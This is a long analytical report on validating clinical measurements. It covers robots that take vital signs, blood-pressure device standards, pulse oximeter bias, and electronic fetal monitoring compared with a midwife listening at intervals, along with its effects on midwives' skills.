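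n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.85 − 0.70)²

The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, which rounds up to 118. A slightly stricter version gives 121, so about 120 checked readings in each period are enough. If each reading takes two people five minutes, that is 20 hours of staff time per period.

Smaller losses are much harder to detect. The hospital would need about 900 readings in each period to detect a fall from 85% to 80%. If a ward checks 30 readings a year and finds no significant change, that is little evidence that skills have not declined.

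The formula also assumes that the readings are independent, but repeated readings from one nurse are not, because a nurse who lets the air out too fast will probably do so every time. Testing 120 nurses once is better than testing 12 nurses ten times. If the hospital tests 40 nurses three times each, and each nurse's readings are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), it needs about 40% more readings, or roughly 170 in total.

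The choice of patients matters as much as the number. If examiners pick calm patients with strong, regular pulses, nearly everyone will pass, and the hospital won't learn whether staff can take manual readings on the patients who need them. The hospital should include the same share of patients with irregular pulses or low blood pressure in both periods. It should also record how busy the ward was at each test, because the lack of data on time pressure makes the Polish result hard to interpret.

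Finally, the hospital should note how each nurse trained. A ward's average can fall from 85% to 70% without any nurse getting worse, because nurses who learned with an automatic cuff replace retiring nurses who learned with a stethoscope. Refresher sessions would help if the same nurses scored lower the second time. If only the newcomers score badly, they never learned the skill and need to be taught it from the beginning.

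## Robots that take vital signs, and how their readings are validated

A robot can do much of the work that an automatic cuff still leaves to the nurse, so nobody has to come to the bedside for observations. Developers usually build these robots either to protect staff on wards where every visit exposes them to infection or radiation, or to save staff time on other wards.

Most of these robots are prototypes. Their developers have more often asked patients whether they liked the robot than checked whether its readings were accurate. This is a weakness because a wrong reading is more likely to go unnoticed when no nurse is at the bedside.

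### Robots that a clinician controls

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Boston mounted cameras and a tablet on a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics and named it Dr. Spot. A clinician steers it up to the patient with a handheld controller, talks to the patient by video and sees the readings on a screen. *Mobile Robotic Platform for Contactless Vital Sign Monitoring* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how an infrared camera measures skin temperature and also finds the breathing rate, by detecting the patient's face mask warming with each breath out and cooling with each breath in. Three other cameras detect the pulse from tiny colour changes in the forehead, but the robot doesn't measure blood pressure.

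The researchers tested the breathing measurement on ten healthy volunteers two metres away, who breathed at coached rates from 6 to 35 a minute. Over 30 seconds, the average error in either direction was 1.6 breaths a minute. For pulse at two metres, it was 7.5 beats a minute. If the pulse errors follow a bell curve around zero, about one reading in 20 would be wrong by more than 18 beats a minute, which is enough to change a NEWS2 score.

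Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems*, also used the robot to interview 40 patients in a Boston emergency department, but did not test its vital-sign readings on them. Of these patients, 33 found the encounter as satisfactory as meeting the clinician in person. All 40 were medically stable and had agreed to the robot interview.

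With a robot like this, someone with clinical training still sees the patient, though only on a screen, and can ask why a pulse is fast. Huang told Physics World that the developers' next steps included a fully autonomous version that would need no clinical staff (*Dog-like robot measures patients' vital signs remotely*, 2020).

Hands-on tasks are harder to do by remote control. In *Humanoids in Hospitals* (Atar, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a remotely operated humanoid held a digital stethoscope against a person's chest, but the robot's vibrations partly masked the sounds.

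### Robots that guide the patient

Other robots have no clinician operating them, and patients do part of the nurse's job. The HEART-POD project in Dundee adapted a commercial robot called Temi, a touchscreen on wheels, for the annual check-ups of people with heart and circulatory disease. It plays videos showing patients how to measure their own height, weight, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, turns patients' spoken answers to health questions into coded data.

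Heriot-Watt University's press release *Robot helps transform cardiovascular health checks in Scottish NHS GP surgery* says the team tried the prototype in a GP surgery over two days in March 2026, with 12 patients and 9 staff. The participants ranked accuracy as their top priority, but the release reports no test of it. The trial was a workshop for gathering opinions, and it revealed practical problems with the microphone and privacy. One patient, a retired NHS worker, said he had answered the robot's questions honestly because he felt no social pressure from a machine.

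DAISY, a humanoid device at Scarborough Hospital in England, does something similar for people arriving at the emergency department. The patient enters symptoms on a touchscreen, then follows instructions to measure temperature, blood pressure, breathing rate, pulse and oxygen saturation with devices in a private cubicle. The software compiles a report for the clinician.

The pilot's ISRCTN registry entry, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), specifies that an observer sat in the cubicle and stepped in only if the patient asked. Patients then returned to their original place in the queue for ordinary triage. In *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025), York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust promised that clinicians would base treatment only on their own diagnosis. The pilot enrolled 156 people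 and finished in March 2026. The registry entry had no results when staff last edited it that April.

Alexandra Hospital in Singapore tried a robot called Florence for eight months, until April 2022. The Straits Times' *Robotic nursing assistant can take patients’ vital signs* (2022) describes how the robot identifies patients from a wrist tag or by image recognition, moves to the nearer side of the bed, and measures vital signs with a camera, sensors and a pulse oximeter. The readings go directly into the national health record, so a nurse who wants to question one has to look it up afterwards.

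These robots depend on patients who can follow instructions. The DAISY pilot sensibly excluded anyone who had reduced consciousness or urgently needed resuscitation, but a nurse has to include drowsy and newly confused patients in a round of observations, and they are often the sickest people on the ward. A patient who puts on a cuff alone may also choose the wrong size or wrap it over a sleeve, and the robot will still display a plausible reading.

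### The trial in Shanghai and Wuhan

*Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports a more formal test of a robot's readings. The patients had swallowed radioactive iodine, mostly to destroy any thyroid cancer left after surgery, and gave off radiation for some time afterwards. Nurses on such wards wear protective clothing and keep their visits short, so they see less of their patients. The robot drives to the patient and measures blood pressure, temperature and radiation.

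The trial took place at three hospitals in Shanghai and Wuhan between April and September 2018 and included 72 patients aged 20 to 60. The robot and staff using conventional instruments both measured each patient, in random order. The trial randomised only the order of measurement, not whether patients were looked after by a robot or by nurses, so it can't show whether the robot helps staff notice deterioration. The researchers also didn't measure how much radiation the staff received or how long they spent in the rooms, both of which the robot was meant to reduce.

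The robot got a blood pressure reading at the first attempt from all 72 patients, while the conventional cuff did so for 68. Twelve patients had adverse events during the study, none serious, and the researchers attributed none to the robot. Seventy-one patients were satisfied with the robot and 67 with the conventional method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The readings were also close on average:

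| Measurement | Average difference (robot minus conventional) | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | −1.0 | −11.95 to 9.90 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | −1.7 | −10.4 to 7.0 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | −0.7 | −11.95 to 10.6 |
| Temperature (°C) | −0.09 | −0.37 to 0.19 |

### Bias and limits of agreement

To compare two devices, researchers subtract one reading from the other for each patient. If the robot shows 118 and the cuff 120, the difference is −2. The average of these differences is the bias. In this trial, the robot's systolic readings were on average about 1 mmHg lower than the cuff's, which is trivial.

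But a small bias doesn't mean that the devices agree. If a robot read 20 mmHg too high in half the patients and 20 too low in the other half, its bias would be zero and it would be useless. Researchers therefore also report how widely the differences scatter, which they measure by the standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the two limits of agreement:

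limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation

Li and colleagues give the limits, so the standard deviation follows from the distance between them:

(9.90 + 11.95) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 21.85 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 5.6 mmHg

This means that when the cuff shows 105, the robot will usually show between 93 and 115. On the NEWS2 chart, 93 scores 2 points, 105 scores 1 and 115 scores none, so two devices with almost no average difference can still give the same patient different scores.

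The paper mislabels these limits of agreement as a "95% CI", or confidence interval. A confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average difference, and here it is about −2.3 to 0.3 mmHg (−1.0 ± 1.3). Testing ten times as many patients would make it much narrower, but the limits of agreement would stay about as wide, because they describe how far apart the two devices' readings can be for one person.

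### Problems with the trial's conclusions

Li and colleagues conclude that the robot's results did not differ significantly from those of the conventional instruments, but their own figures contradict this. They set the threshold for significance at P = 0.05, then report P values of 0.0001 for temperature, 0.044 for blood pressure and 0.023 for radiation as showing no difference. A more detailed table gives 0.08 for systolic pressure and 0.009 for diastolic. Of all these values, only the systolic one is above the threshold.

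This error matters less than it seems because the differences in that table are small. The robot read 0.15 °C and 1.4 mmHg diastolic below the conventional instruments, which would rarely change treatment. The P value was also a poor test of agreement because it concerns only the average difference. A robot that read 20 mmHg too high as often as 20 mmHg too low would easily pass.

The paper also gives the average systolic difference as −1.03 in one place and −1.17 in another. Its limits of agreement for radiation don't contain the bias, as they should, and are identical to the limits for heart rate, so they were probably copied by mistake. These errors are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, though they don't prove that the robot is inaccurate.

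A bigger problem is that the conventional instrument used for comparison was itself an automatic cuff. The robot also uses an arm cuff, and if it estimates pressure from small oscillations in cuff pressure, as most automatic devices do, the two are likely to give wrong readings in the same patients. If a patient's true systolic pressure is 88 mmHg and both devices show 102, the trial counts a dangerous error as perfect agreement.

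The comparison could also have made the robot look worse than it is. The scatter of 5.6 mmHg includes the robot's errors, the cuff's errors, and any real change in the patient's pressure between the two readings. If the two devices were equally imprecise and their errors unrelated, each would have a standard deviation of only about 4 mmHg. The trial provides no way to tell which of these happened.

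The researchers also excluded anyone with heart disease, an abnormal heart rhythm, cognitive impairment, or poor hearing or eyesight. The trial therefore left out the patients most likely to expose a fault in an automatic cuff. This matters even on a thyroid ward, because five of the 72 patients were being treated for an overactive thyroid, a common cause of atrial fibrillation.

Li and colleagues suggest that the robot could also work on COVID-19 isolation wards. Patients there would be older and much sicker than the trial's participants, whose median age was 39.5, so the trial does not show how accurate the robot would be on those wards.

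### What the international standard requires

Blood pressure devices have had formal validation tests for decades. The current one is ISO 81060-2, from the International Organization for Standardization. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Non-invasive Sphygmomanometers* (2021), a sphygmomanometer being a device for measuring blood pressure. The Chinese trial differs from it in several ways:

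| | ISO 81060-2 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least 85 | 72 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 255 | 72 |
| Comparison | Trained listeners with a stethoscope, or a sensor inside an artery | An automatic cuff |
| High systolic pressure | At least 5% of readings at 160 or above | None (the highest was 153) |
| Men and women | At least 30% of each | 37.5% men, 62.5% women |

The researchers can't fairly be blamed for missing every detail, because ISO (2018) published this edition in November, after their trial had ended. The robot had also passed a registration inspection at a medical device testing institute in Shanghai, which may have checked its cuff separately. But the basic pass mark dates from a 1987 American standard, so the idea of a stricter test was not new.

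Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues explain how to run the test in *Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies*. The person sits in a quiet room for at least five minutes with back and arm supported. After a practice round, the team takes seven readings from the same arm, alternating between the reference method and the new device, starting and ending with the reference. The team compares each device reading with the average of the reference readings just before and after it. This reduces the effect of real changes in pressure. The Chinese trial used a single pair of readings, which cannot separate those changes from error.

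A device has to meet two criteria. First, across all 255 pairs, the bias must be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction and the standard deviation no more than 8 mmHg. For the second, the team averages each person's three differences and calculates the standard deviation of those 85 averages. This must be no more than 6.95 mmHg if the bias is zero, and the limit gets stricter as the bias grows. At the zero-bias limit, about 85% of people would have an average error of 10 mmHg or less.

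The Chinese robot's systolic readings had a bias of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 5.6, which would comfortably meet the first criterion. This is encouraging, but the figures come from the wrong comparison and from people whose blood pressure was easier to measure.

A device that passes the standard can still be inaccurate for an individual patient. With no bias and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, its limits of agreement would be about 16 mmHg either way. The standard tests whether a device is good enough for general use, so a nurse still has reason to repeat a reading that doesn't fit the patient.

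The weaknesses of the Chinese trial are common. *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation*, a 2026 review, compared studies of methods that estimate blood pressure from how fast the pulse travels along the arteries. About 68% of the studies used an automatic device as the reference, and only two had enough participants to satisfy ISO 81060-2. According to *History and evolution of blood pressure measurement*, a 2024 review, a company can market a blood pressure device in the United States without submitting validation data, and some manufacturers have refused to share theirs when asked.

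### Validation still depends on the stethoscope

Automatic cuffs are usually validated against manual stethoscope readings, a skill the cuffs have replaced on the wards. Two trained observers listen through a double stethoscope, without seeing each other's results or the device's, and the average of their readings is the reference. If their readings differ by more than 4 mmHg, the team discards them and repeats the measurement.

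The observers must first qualify by taking ten readings on each of five people, together with an expert. Of the 50 differences between observers, at least 45 must be within 5 mmHg and at least 48 within 10 mmHg. Those who fail get more training. Researchers were still working this way in 2026, when *Accuracy Assessment of a Wrist-Worn Oscillometric Blood Pressure Device* used two people listening simultaneously to check a device in children.

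The listeners can agree and still be wrong. Both hear the same cuff deflate, so if the air escapes too fast, both will hear the first tap late and write down the same low number. The standard therefore fixes the deflation rate at 2 to 3 mmHg a second and requires an experienced supervisor to oversee the whole procedure. These safeguards also depend on people who know how to take a blood pressure properly.

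A validation study needs two observers and a supervisor, so a country could test devices with a few specialist teams and would not need every nurse to stay skilled in the manual method for that purpose. Today, those teams can recruit clinicians who learned it as students and used it on patients. If students stop learning it, the teams will have to train people from scratch for a task that exists mainly in research.

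The standard allows one alternative that needs no listening, a pressure sensor inside an artery. But inserting one is invasive, and the standard advises against doing it solely to test a device. Researchers are therefore mostly limited to patients who already have one, such as those in intensive care or having major surgery.

Validation also leaves out some of the patients whose readings matter most on a ward. Under the guidance, researchers exclude anyone whose first or last sound is inaudible, and normally anyone whose systolic pressure varies by more than 12 mmHg between reference readings. People in shock could meet both exclusion criteria. Stergiou and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on a reference method or a validation procedure for atrial fibrillation. A hospital can therefore have no good evidence about how a validated cuff performs in patients with a very irregular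 pulse.

The test also only measures a device's accuracy when it is used competently. The supervisor takes the readings after learning how the new device works, whereas with HEART-POD and DAISY, patients take their own after watching a video or reading instructions. The DAISY pilot used approved and calibrated devices, but approval can't guarantee a correct reading from someone who has never put on a cuff. A fair test of such a robot would have patients measure themselves as they would in practice, and then have trained observers retake their blood pressure immediately afterwards.

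### Why the test must include the intended patients

The best-known validation failure involves the pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light is absorbed by the pulsing blood in the finger. Manufacturers calibrate it on volunteers who breathe air with reduced oxygen while researchers take blood samples. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin.

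In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from patients at the University of Michigan's hospital with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which look acceptable or nearly so, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. This threefold difference is hard to explain by chance, but the study relied on existing records and used race as a stand-in for skin colour, so it can't show exactly how the error depends on pigment.

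On the NEWS2 chart, a saturation of 91% or below scores 3 points and 96% scores none. If the oximeter shows 96% when the true saturation is 87%, the patient's score is 3 points too low and they may not be given oxygen. A nurse checking for blue lips is unlikely to catch the error if the patient has dark skin, because the colour is harder to see.

An average over the wrong mix of people can hide such an error. Suppose researchers test an oximeter on 90 people with light skin, for whom it is right on average, and 10 people with dark skin, for whom it reads 3 points too high. The overall bias is (90 × 0 + 10 × 3) ÷ 100 = 0.3 points, which looks excellent even though the device is inaccurate for one of the groups that will use it. Testing more people in the same proportions would make the 0.3 more precise without revealing the problem.

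In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing oximeters on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 volunteers and call for a range of skin tones, so that manufacturers could check whether accuracy differs between them. The draft is a proposal, and even final FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. The draft also doesn't address the oximeters that hospitals already own.

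ISO 81060-2 addresses this problem for blood pressure by requiring extra tests. If there is evidence that a device may be less accurate in a group of patients, a maker who intends it for that group must test it on them too, with at least 35 extra people if the device has already passed in the general population. Stergiou and colleagues include young children, pregnant women and people with very large arms among these groups. A robot's intended patients should presumably also include people who are frail, frightened or hard of hearing, whom the Chinese trial largely excluded.

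Putting a sensor on a robot does not correct the sensor's faults, including the bias of the oximeters that Florence and HEART-POD use to measure oxygen saturation. The Boston team reported measuring oxygen saturation by camera in an early preprint but left this out of the peer-reviewed paper. Huang and colleagues wrote that calibrating for lighting and skin tone would take a huge amount of experimentation. Using cameras to monitor patients in psychiatric bedrooms raises further validation questions.

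### Where the saved time goes

Hospitals could use these robots to replace nursing staff rather than to give nurses more time with patients, which is the benefit supporters often cite. In the Florence trial, the hospital calculated how long nurses spent taking vital signs and delivering medication and other items, and concluded that the robot could replace at least two nursing staff over a year. In the article that reported this estimate, the hospital's assistant director of nursing also said that Florence could free nurses for other work, including home visits.

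If a hospital uses the hours a robot saves to employ two fewer nurses, the remaining nurses have no more time than before. If it keeps those nurses and sends them on home visits, patients at home gain, but patients on the ward spend less time with nurses. Either choice may be reasonable in a country short of nurses, but neither gives more attention to the patients whose vital signs the robot takes.

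The size of the claim is plausible. By Briggs and colleagues' timings, observations on a 30-bed ward take ten hours a day, or roughly 3,650 hours a year, and a full-time nurse works perhaps 1,700 to 2,000. A robot that took over every round would therefore save about two posts, even without deliveries. This assumes that the robot needs no help, but somebody has to clean it, deal with failed readings and see the patients it can't measure. Lawrence Ho, who directs a centre for healthcare innovation in the same hospital group, told The Straits Times that it was still unclear whether the savings would justify the cost.

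By the same figures, with four rounds a day at about five minutes a patient, each patient could lose up to 20 minutes of daily contact with a nurse. The actual loss would be smaller because some of that time goes to walking and finding equipment. To keep contact at its old level, nurses would have to spend most of the time they save with the same patients. Required visits every six hours ensure that a nurse sees even the patients who ask for nothing, and nurses could easily put off seeing those patients if the visits became optional.

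The retired NHS worker who tried HEART-POD expected that his GP would already have the measurements and could spend the appointment talking to him. This could well happen if appointments stay the same length. But the project's backers also hope for efficiencies in a health service under pressure to do more with less, and a surgery could just as easily shorten appointments and see more people. Patients would then wait less for an appointment but have no more time to talk with the doctor than before.

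DAISY moves some of the work to the patient, who may spend up to half an hour with the machine. People in an emergency department are usually waiting anyway, so this may be little inconvenience to them. According to the ISRCTN entry, the project aims to free up staff and reduce waiting times. The pilot could not have freed up staff, because every patient still had ordinary triage and a researcher sat in the cubicle.

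Remote control saves even less time, since a trained clinician has to drive the robot and conduct the interview. Its benefit is protection from infection, which is why isolation wards aim to reduce contact. Less contact is still hard on patients, who may spend days alone.

In *Evaluating the Use of a Robot in a Hematological Intensive Care Unit*, Falcone, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2023) used a robot to try to make up for such isolation. On an Italian ward for people with blood diseases, smartwatches took the vital signs, and in a later phase four other patients used the robot for video calls with relatives, a psychologist or a dietician. The researchers say the calls reduced stress, but there were only six calls, and the patients completed the stress questionnaire only afterwards, so there was no earlier score for comparison.

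None of these robot projects has reported how long nurses spent with patients before and after the robot arrived. Observers could measure this without much difficulty by timing contact on several wards for a few weeks, introducing the robot on half of them, and then timing contact again on all of them. They would need to record minutes for each patient, because the average could stay the same while talkative patients gained time and quiet or confused ones lost it. They should also record staffing levels, since nurses on a ward that has lost two posts can't be expected to talk with patients more. Until someone does this, the claim that robots give nurses more time for their patients rests on the hope that hospitals will use the savings that way.

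## Electronic fetal monitoring and the midwife's hands-on check

Midwives used to follow a baby's condition during labour by listening to its heartbeat at intervals. In the later twentieth century, hospitals began to use electronic monitors that record the heartbeat continuously. This is the longest-running case of a machine replacing a hands-on check, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than any robot. Trials with more than 33,000 women have compared how babies fared under the two methods. The results gave hospitals little reason to monitor every woman continuously, yet this has become the default on many labour wards.

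### Listening at intervals

Each contraction briefly reduces the baby's oxygen supply. Most babies cope well, but one that goes short of oxygen for too long can suffer brain damage or die. A change in heart rate is one of the few warnings staff can detect from outside the womb.

A midwife can listen to the baby's heartbeat with a Pinard horn, a small trumpet held between her ear and the mother's abdomen, or with a handheld Doppler device, which detects the heartbeat by ultrasound and plays it through a speaker. British guidance tells midwives to listen for a full minute straight after a contraction, at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour (4 minutes of listening an hour) and every 5 minutes once the mother is pushing (12 minutes an hour). These intervals are based more on common sense than on research, according to *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic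 fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials.

The way a midwife counts also matters. Suppose a baby's heart beats at 140 a minute but slows to 100 for 15 seconds after a contraction. A midwife who counts for the whole minute gets 25 + 35 + 35 + 35 = 130, which is inside the normal range of 110 to 160. If she counts in blocks of 15 seconds, she notices the dip, but a single missed beat changes the result by 4 beats a minute rather than 1. *Intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring practice in different UK birth settings* (Douthwaite, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) found at least six counting methods in use and no research evidence that favours any of them.

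### The continuous trace and the central screen

The electronic monitor is a cardiotocograph, or CTG. One sensor on a belt round the mother's abdomen picks up the baby's heartbeat, another picks up her contractions, and the machine plots both as a continuous trace. The trace shows details a listener can't hear, such as small variations from beat to beat and the exact shape and timing of each dip in heart rate. The belts make it harder for the mother to move around or change position, and she usually can't use a birthing pool.

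The CTG automates measurement and recording, but someone still has to interpret the trace. Clinicians often disagree about the same trace, and the same clinician may read it differently on another day. Many alarming patterns also turn out to be harmless. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a false positive rate as high as 99.8% when certain patterns are used to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder. At that rate, about two in every 1,000 babies with such a trace would go on to have cerebral palsy.

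A central screen shows the traces from many rooms at once, usually in an office or at the nurses' station. For example, PAHT's *Central Cardiotocography CTG Monitoring* (2023) describes how an NHS trust connected 11 machines to a screen in the labour ward office. The aim was to let clinicians watch every baby's heart rate at all times and make them more likely to spot an abnormality.

### Results of the trials

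Alfirevic and colleagues pooled 12 trials in which some women had continuous monitoring and others had a midwife who listened at intervals.

| Outcome per 1,000 births | Listening | Continuous trace | 95% confidence interval for the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 36 | 59 | 47 to 75 |
| Birth with forceps or vacuum | 102 | 118 | 103 to 136 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
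| Death during or soon after labour | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 2 to 9 |

Continuous monitoring halved the rate of seizures, but because seizures are rare, this prevents only one or two per 1,000 births. There would also be about 23 more caesareans per 1,000 births, or very roughly 12 to 15 for each baby spared a seizure. There was no clear difference in deaths or cerebral palsy.

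The trials were too small to settle whether continuous monitoring saves lives. Deaths were 14% lower with continuous monitoring, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 250,000 women in each group to confirm a reduction of that size, by the formula given earlier for blood pressure checks. The results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit of one death prevented in about every 800 births, but also with a small increase in deaths. The figure for cerebral palsy is even less certain because it comes from only two trials.

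Most of the trials comparing electronic monitoring with a midwife's listening took place before 1994, and only two were of high quality. One 1985 trial of almost 13,000 women dominates the results. All the women had one-to-one care throughout labour, so midwives could listen as often as the protocol required, which a midwife looking after three women may not manage. The women on monitors also had a midwife in the room to watch the trace, so the trial can't show how a monitor performs when nobody is beside it.

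Caesareans have also become much more common since then. In a British and Irish trial of monitored women between 2010 and 2013, about 24% had one, compared with 3.6% of women in the listening groups of the older trials. The figure of 23 extra caesareans per 1,000 may therefore be far from the actual increase on a ward today.

The reviewers found no newer trial of the basic comparison when they last searched, in November 2016. AusDoc's *Intermittent auscultation ‘best’ for fetal monitoring in labour* reports a later analysis that combined direct and indirect comparisons from 33 studies with more than 118,000 patients. Its researchers also favoured listening at intervals, but the analysis's larger size can't make up for the age of the trials it includes.

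### Software that reads the trace

If the main problem is that people misread the trace, software that reads it consistently should help. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) tested this at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. The researchers randomly assigned 47,062 women, all on continuous monitors, to have the software on or off. The software analysed the trace and showed a blue, yellow or red alert according to severity, and staff decided how to respond.

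Poor outcomes were about as common with the software as without it. A poor outcome meant death, brain injury or a stay in the neonatal unit after signs of distress at birth. This happened to 172 of 23,263 babies in the group with the software and 171 of 23,351 in the other group, or 0.7% of each. The confidence interval rules out a reduction in risk of more than about 18%.

The alerts were too common to identify the babies in danger. About 97% of women had at least one, and about 11% had a red one. Even if every baby with a poor outcome had set off a red alert, only about one in 15 labours with a red alert would have had a poor outcome. An expert checked 473 of the traces with red alerts and judged the alert valid in 58%. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's.

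A panel then reviewed the care of 71 babies who had a poor outcome and acid in their blood at birth, a sign of oxygen shortage. In 27 cases, the panel thought better care would probably have changed the outcome. Most preventable failures seemed to occur after staff had recognised the abnormal trace and then made the wrong decision or none. Software that helps people recognise abnormalities can do little about this. The response was also the weak point with early warning scores in Copenhagen.

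*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a 2025 review, questions the null result because the same staff looked after both groups. Staff could have learned from the alerts and become better at reading traces without them. Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen this, but they expected the software to help most with clinicians who are poor at recognising patterns and would not improve through exposure to alerts. The objection would also be stronger if misread traces had caused most of the harm.

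*Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, a 2021 review, gives a simpler explanation. The programs tested in trials mostly look for the same features as clinicians, so adding one is like having a second person read the trace with the same instructions. Software trained to find other patterns might do better, but it would need its own trial.

### The case for continuous monitoring

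Supporters of the monitor can reasonably point to the reduction in newborn seizures, which can be a sign of brain injury. This is the best-supported benefit in the Cochrane review. Nobody knows whether preventing these seizures prevents later disability. Alfirevic and colleagues suggest tracing the babies from the old trials, who are now adults, to find out. Some parents would accept a higher chance of a caesarean to avoid even a small risk of brain injury, and the trial results can't prove them wrong.

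The rationale for continuous monitoring is stronger for women at higher risk, such as those with twins or an induced labour, and guidelines generally recommend it for them. But the trial results for high-risk women were consistent with the overall results, so the recommendation is based more on the greater danger to their babies than on proof that the monitor protects them.

Listening to the fetal heart is not always done well on an ordinary ward, and British inquiries have repeatedly found that poor listening contributed to avoidable harm. While the mother is pushing, a midwife has to listen every five minutes, note the result, support the mother and prepare for the birth, often alone. One unit that answered Douthwaite and colleagues' survey considered this impossible to keep up for long, and brought in a second midwife to do the recording. A monitor keeps recording while the midwife is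 busy, and a colleague can review the last hour of its trace, whereas listening leaves only the midwife's note.

These arguments justify having a monitor available and using it for many women. They are weaker for healthy women with uncomplicated pregnancies when a midwife is free to stay in the room, because the large 1985 trial tested listening in similar conditions.

### Why the monitor became the default

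Norwegian hospitals used a CTG in half of low-risk births and 80% of all births, according to a national survey that Douthwaite and colleagues cite. They relied on listening alone for only 14% of women. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommends listening for women at low risk, so official advice can't explain the monitor's popularity.

Clinicians believed in electronic fetal monitoring from early on. *Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour*, a 2012 review, describes a 1980 survey of 124 American obstetric nurses in which 88% felt that listening could not match the surveillance a monitor provided. In a 1995 survey from the same review, English midwives said they turned to monitors when staffing was poor, a use the reviewer called "monitor as midwife".

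Experience on the ward tends to reinforce the belief. When a trace looks alarming and the baby is born healthy by caesarean, the staff may conclude that the operation saved it. The baby might have been just as healthy without the operation, but nobody can find out. With so many false positives, this must often be the case, and a doctor could spend a whole career without learning which operations were unnecessary.

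Fear of litigation also encourages use of the monitor. Alfirevic and colleagues list usefulness in legal cases among the trace's possible advantages, and cite research in which clinicians thought it offered proof and reduced their risk of criticism and lawsuits. MacLellan, Ade and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring*, found the same view among midwives in England and Wales. One midwife, who had been qualified for two years, called her practice defensive and valued having "the backup of that trace".

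If a baby is injured, a midwife who listened to the heartbeat has only her notes to show that she did it properly, and inquiries often criticise those notes. A monitor leaves a complete record, but that record can also help the parents' lawyers. Nearly three quarters of the women in INFANT had at least one moderate or "yellow" abnormality, so an expert who knows that a baby was injured will often find something on the trace that staff could have acted on. These studies document what clinicians believe about the courts but don't establish whether a trace protects them.

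Ward routines also favour electronic monitoring. MacLellan and colleagues saw staff check during labour whether listening was still suitable, but did not see them check whether a woman on a monitor still needed it. The method usually depended on where a woman gave birth, with listening in midwife-led units and monitors in obstetric units, and staff rarely discussed the choice with her beforehand.

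### Midwives' skill in listening

MacLellan and colleagues observed 11 maternity units for 313 hours in 2024, recorded 37 interviews and had 98 informal conversations. Staff widely reported that midwives used listening less and had become less confident in it. One midwife with 20 years' experience called it a "lost art". Another said the annual refresher course had left listening out ten years earlier because it was the norm, but students and newly qualified midwives now arrived with little experience of it. The researchers saw midwives listening during labour only 13 times, because so few women were monitored that way.

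This looks like never-skilling, where clinicians don't learn a skill in the first place, as well as deskilling. One new midwife was meant to rotate through different units in her first year but spent only one day in the midwife-led unit, because managers kept moving her to cover gaps elsewhere. Douthwaite and colleagues cite a study of 303 British midwifery students. The students knew the theory, but some lacked confidence and blamed this on having too few chances to watch and practise.

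Training doesn't fully make up for this. Of the 174 units in Douthwaite and colleagues' survey, 58% required both training and a test of competence in listening, 30% required only training, and 12% required neither. The Pinard is used less than the Doppler. Although 96% of units had one available, only 20% of midwife-led units typically used it throughout labour.

Almost all of this evidence is about confidence and opportunity. As with the blood pressure cuff, nobody seems to have tested the same midwives before and after monitors became routine. The survey contains one direct hint of a problem. An obstetric unit found on a training day that its midwives often got different heart rates from the same demonstration, and thought this led them to manage labours differently. Any hospital could repeat this cheaply by playing the same ten recordings to every midwife and comparing the answers with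 the true rates, which would be much easier than arranging for two people to listen through one stethoscope.

Midwives can still learn to listen to the fetal heart well where they do it regularly. In two units in MacLellan and colleagues' study, a senior midwife was always on shift to coordinate the midwife-led unit, and midwives listened reliably. Other units paired less confident midwives with a mentor. Midwife-led units accounted for 14% of births in England in 2015, and they maintain the skill for the rest of the service. When a hospital closes one for the night to staff the obstetric unit, midwives also lose that night's practice in listening.

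### Central screens and time at the bedside

A monitor in the room can draw a midwife's attention away from the mother. In *Tending to the machine*, a 2024 study from Australia, women sensed that moving around inconvenienced their midwife, who had to adjust the sensors when they slipped. A central screen lets staff monitor the baby from outside the room, without seeing the mother at all.

In *I'm not doing what I should be doing as a midwife*, Small, Sidebotham and colleagues (2021) used interviews and observation to study an Australian hospital with such a screen. Midwives there described doctors and senior midwives who saw a trace on the screen, decided what to do, and came into the room before speaking to the midwife or the woman. This disrupted the midwives' work and could lead staff to make decisions on incomplete information.

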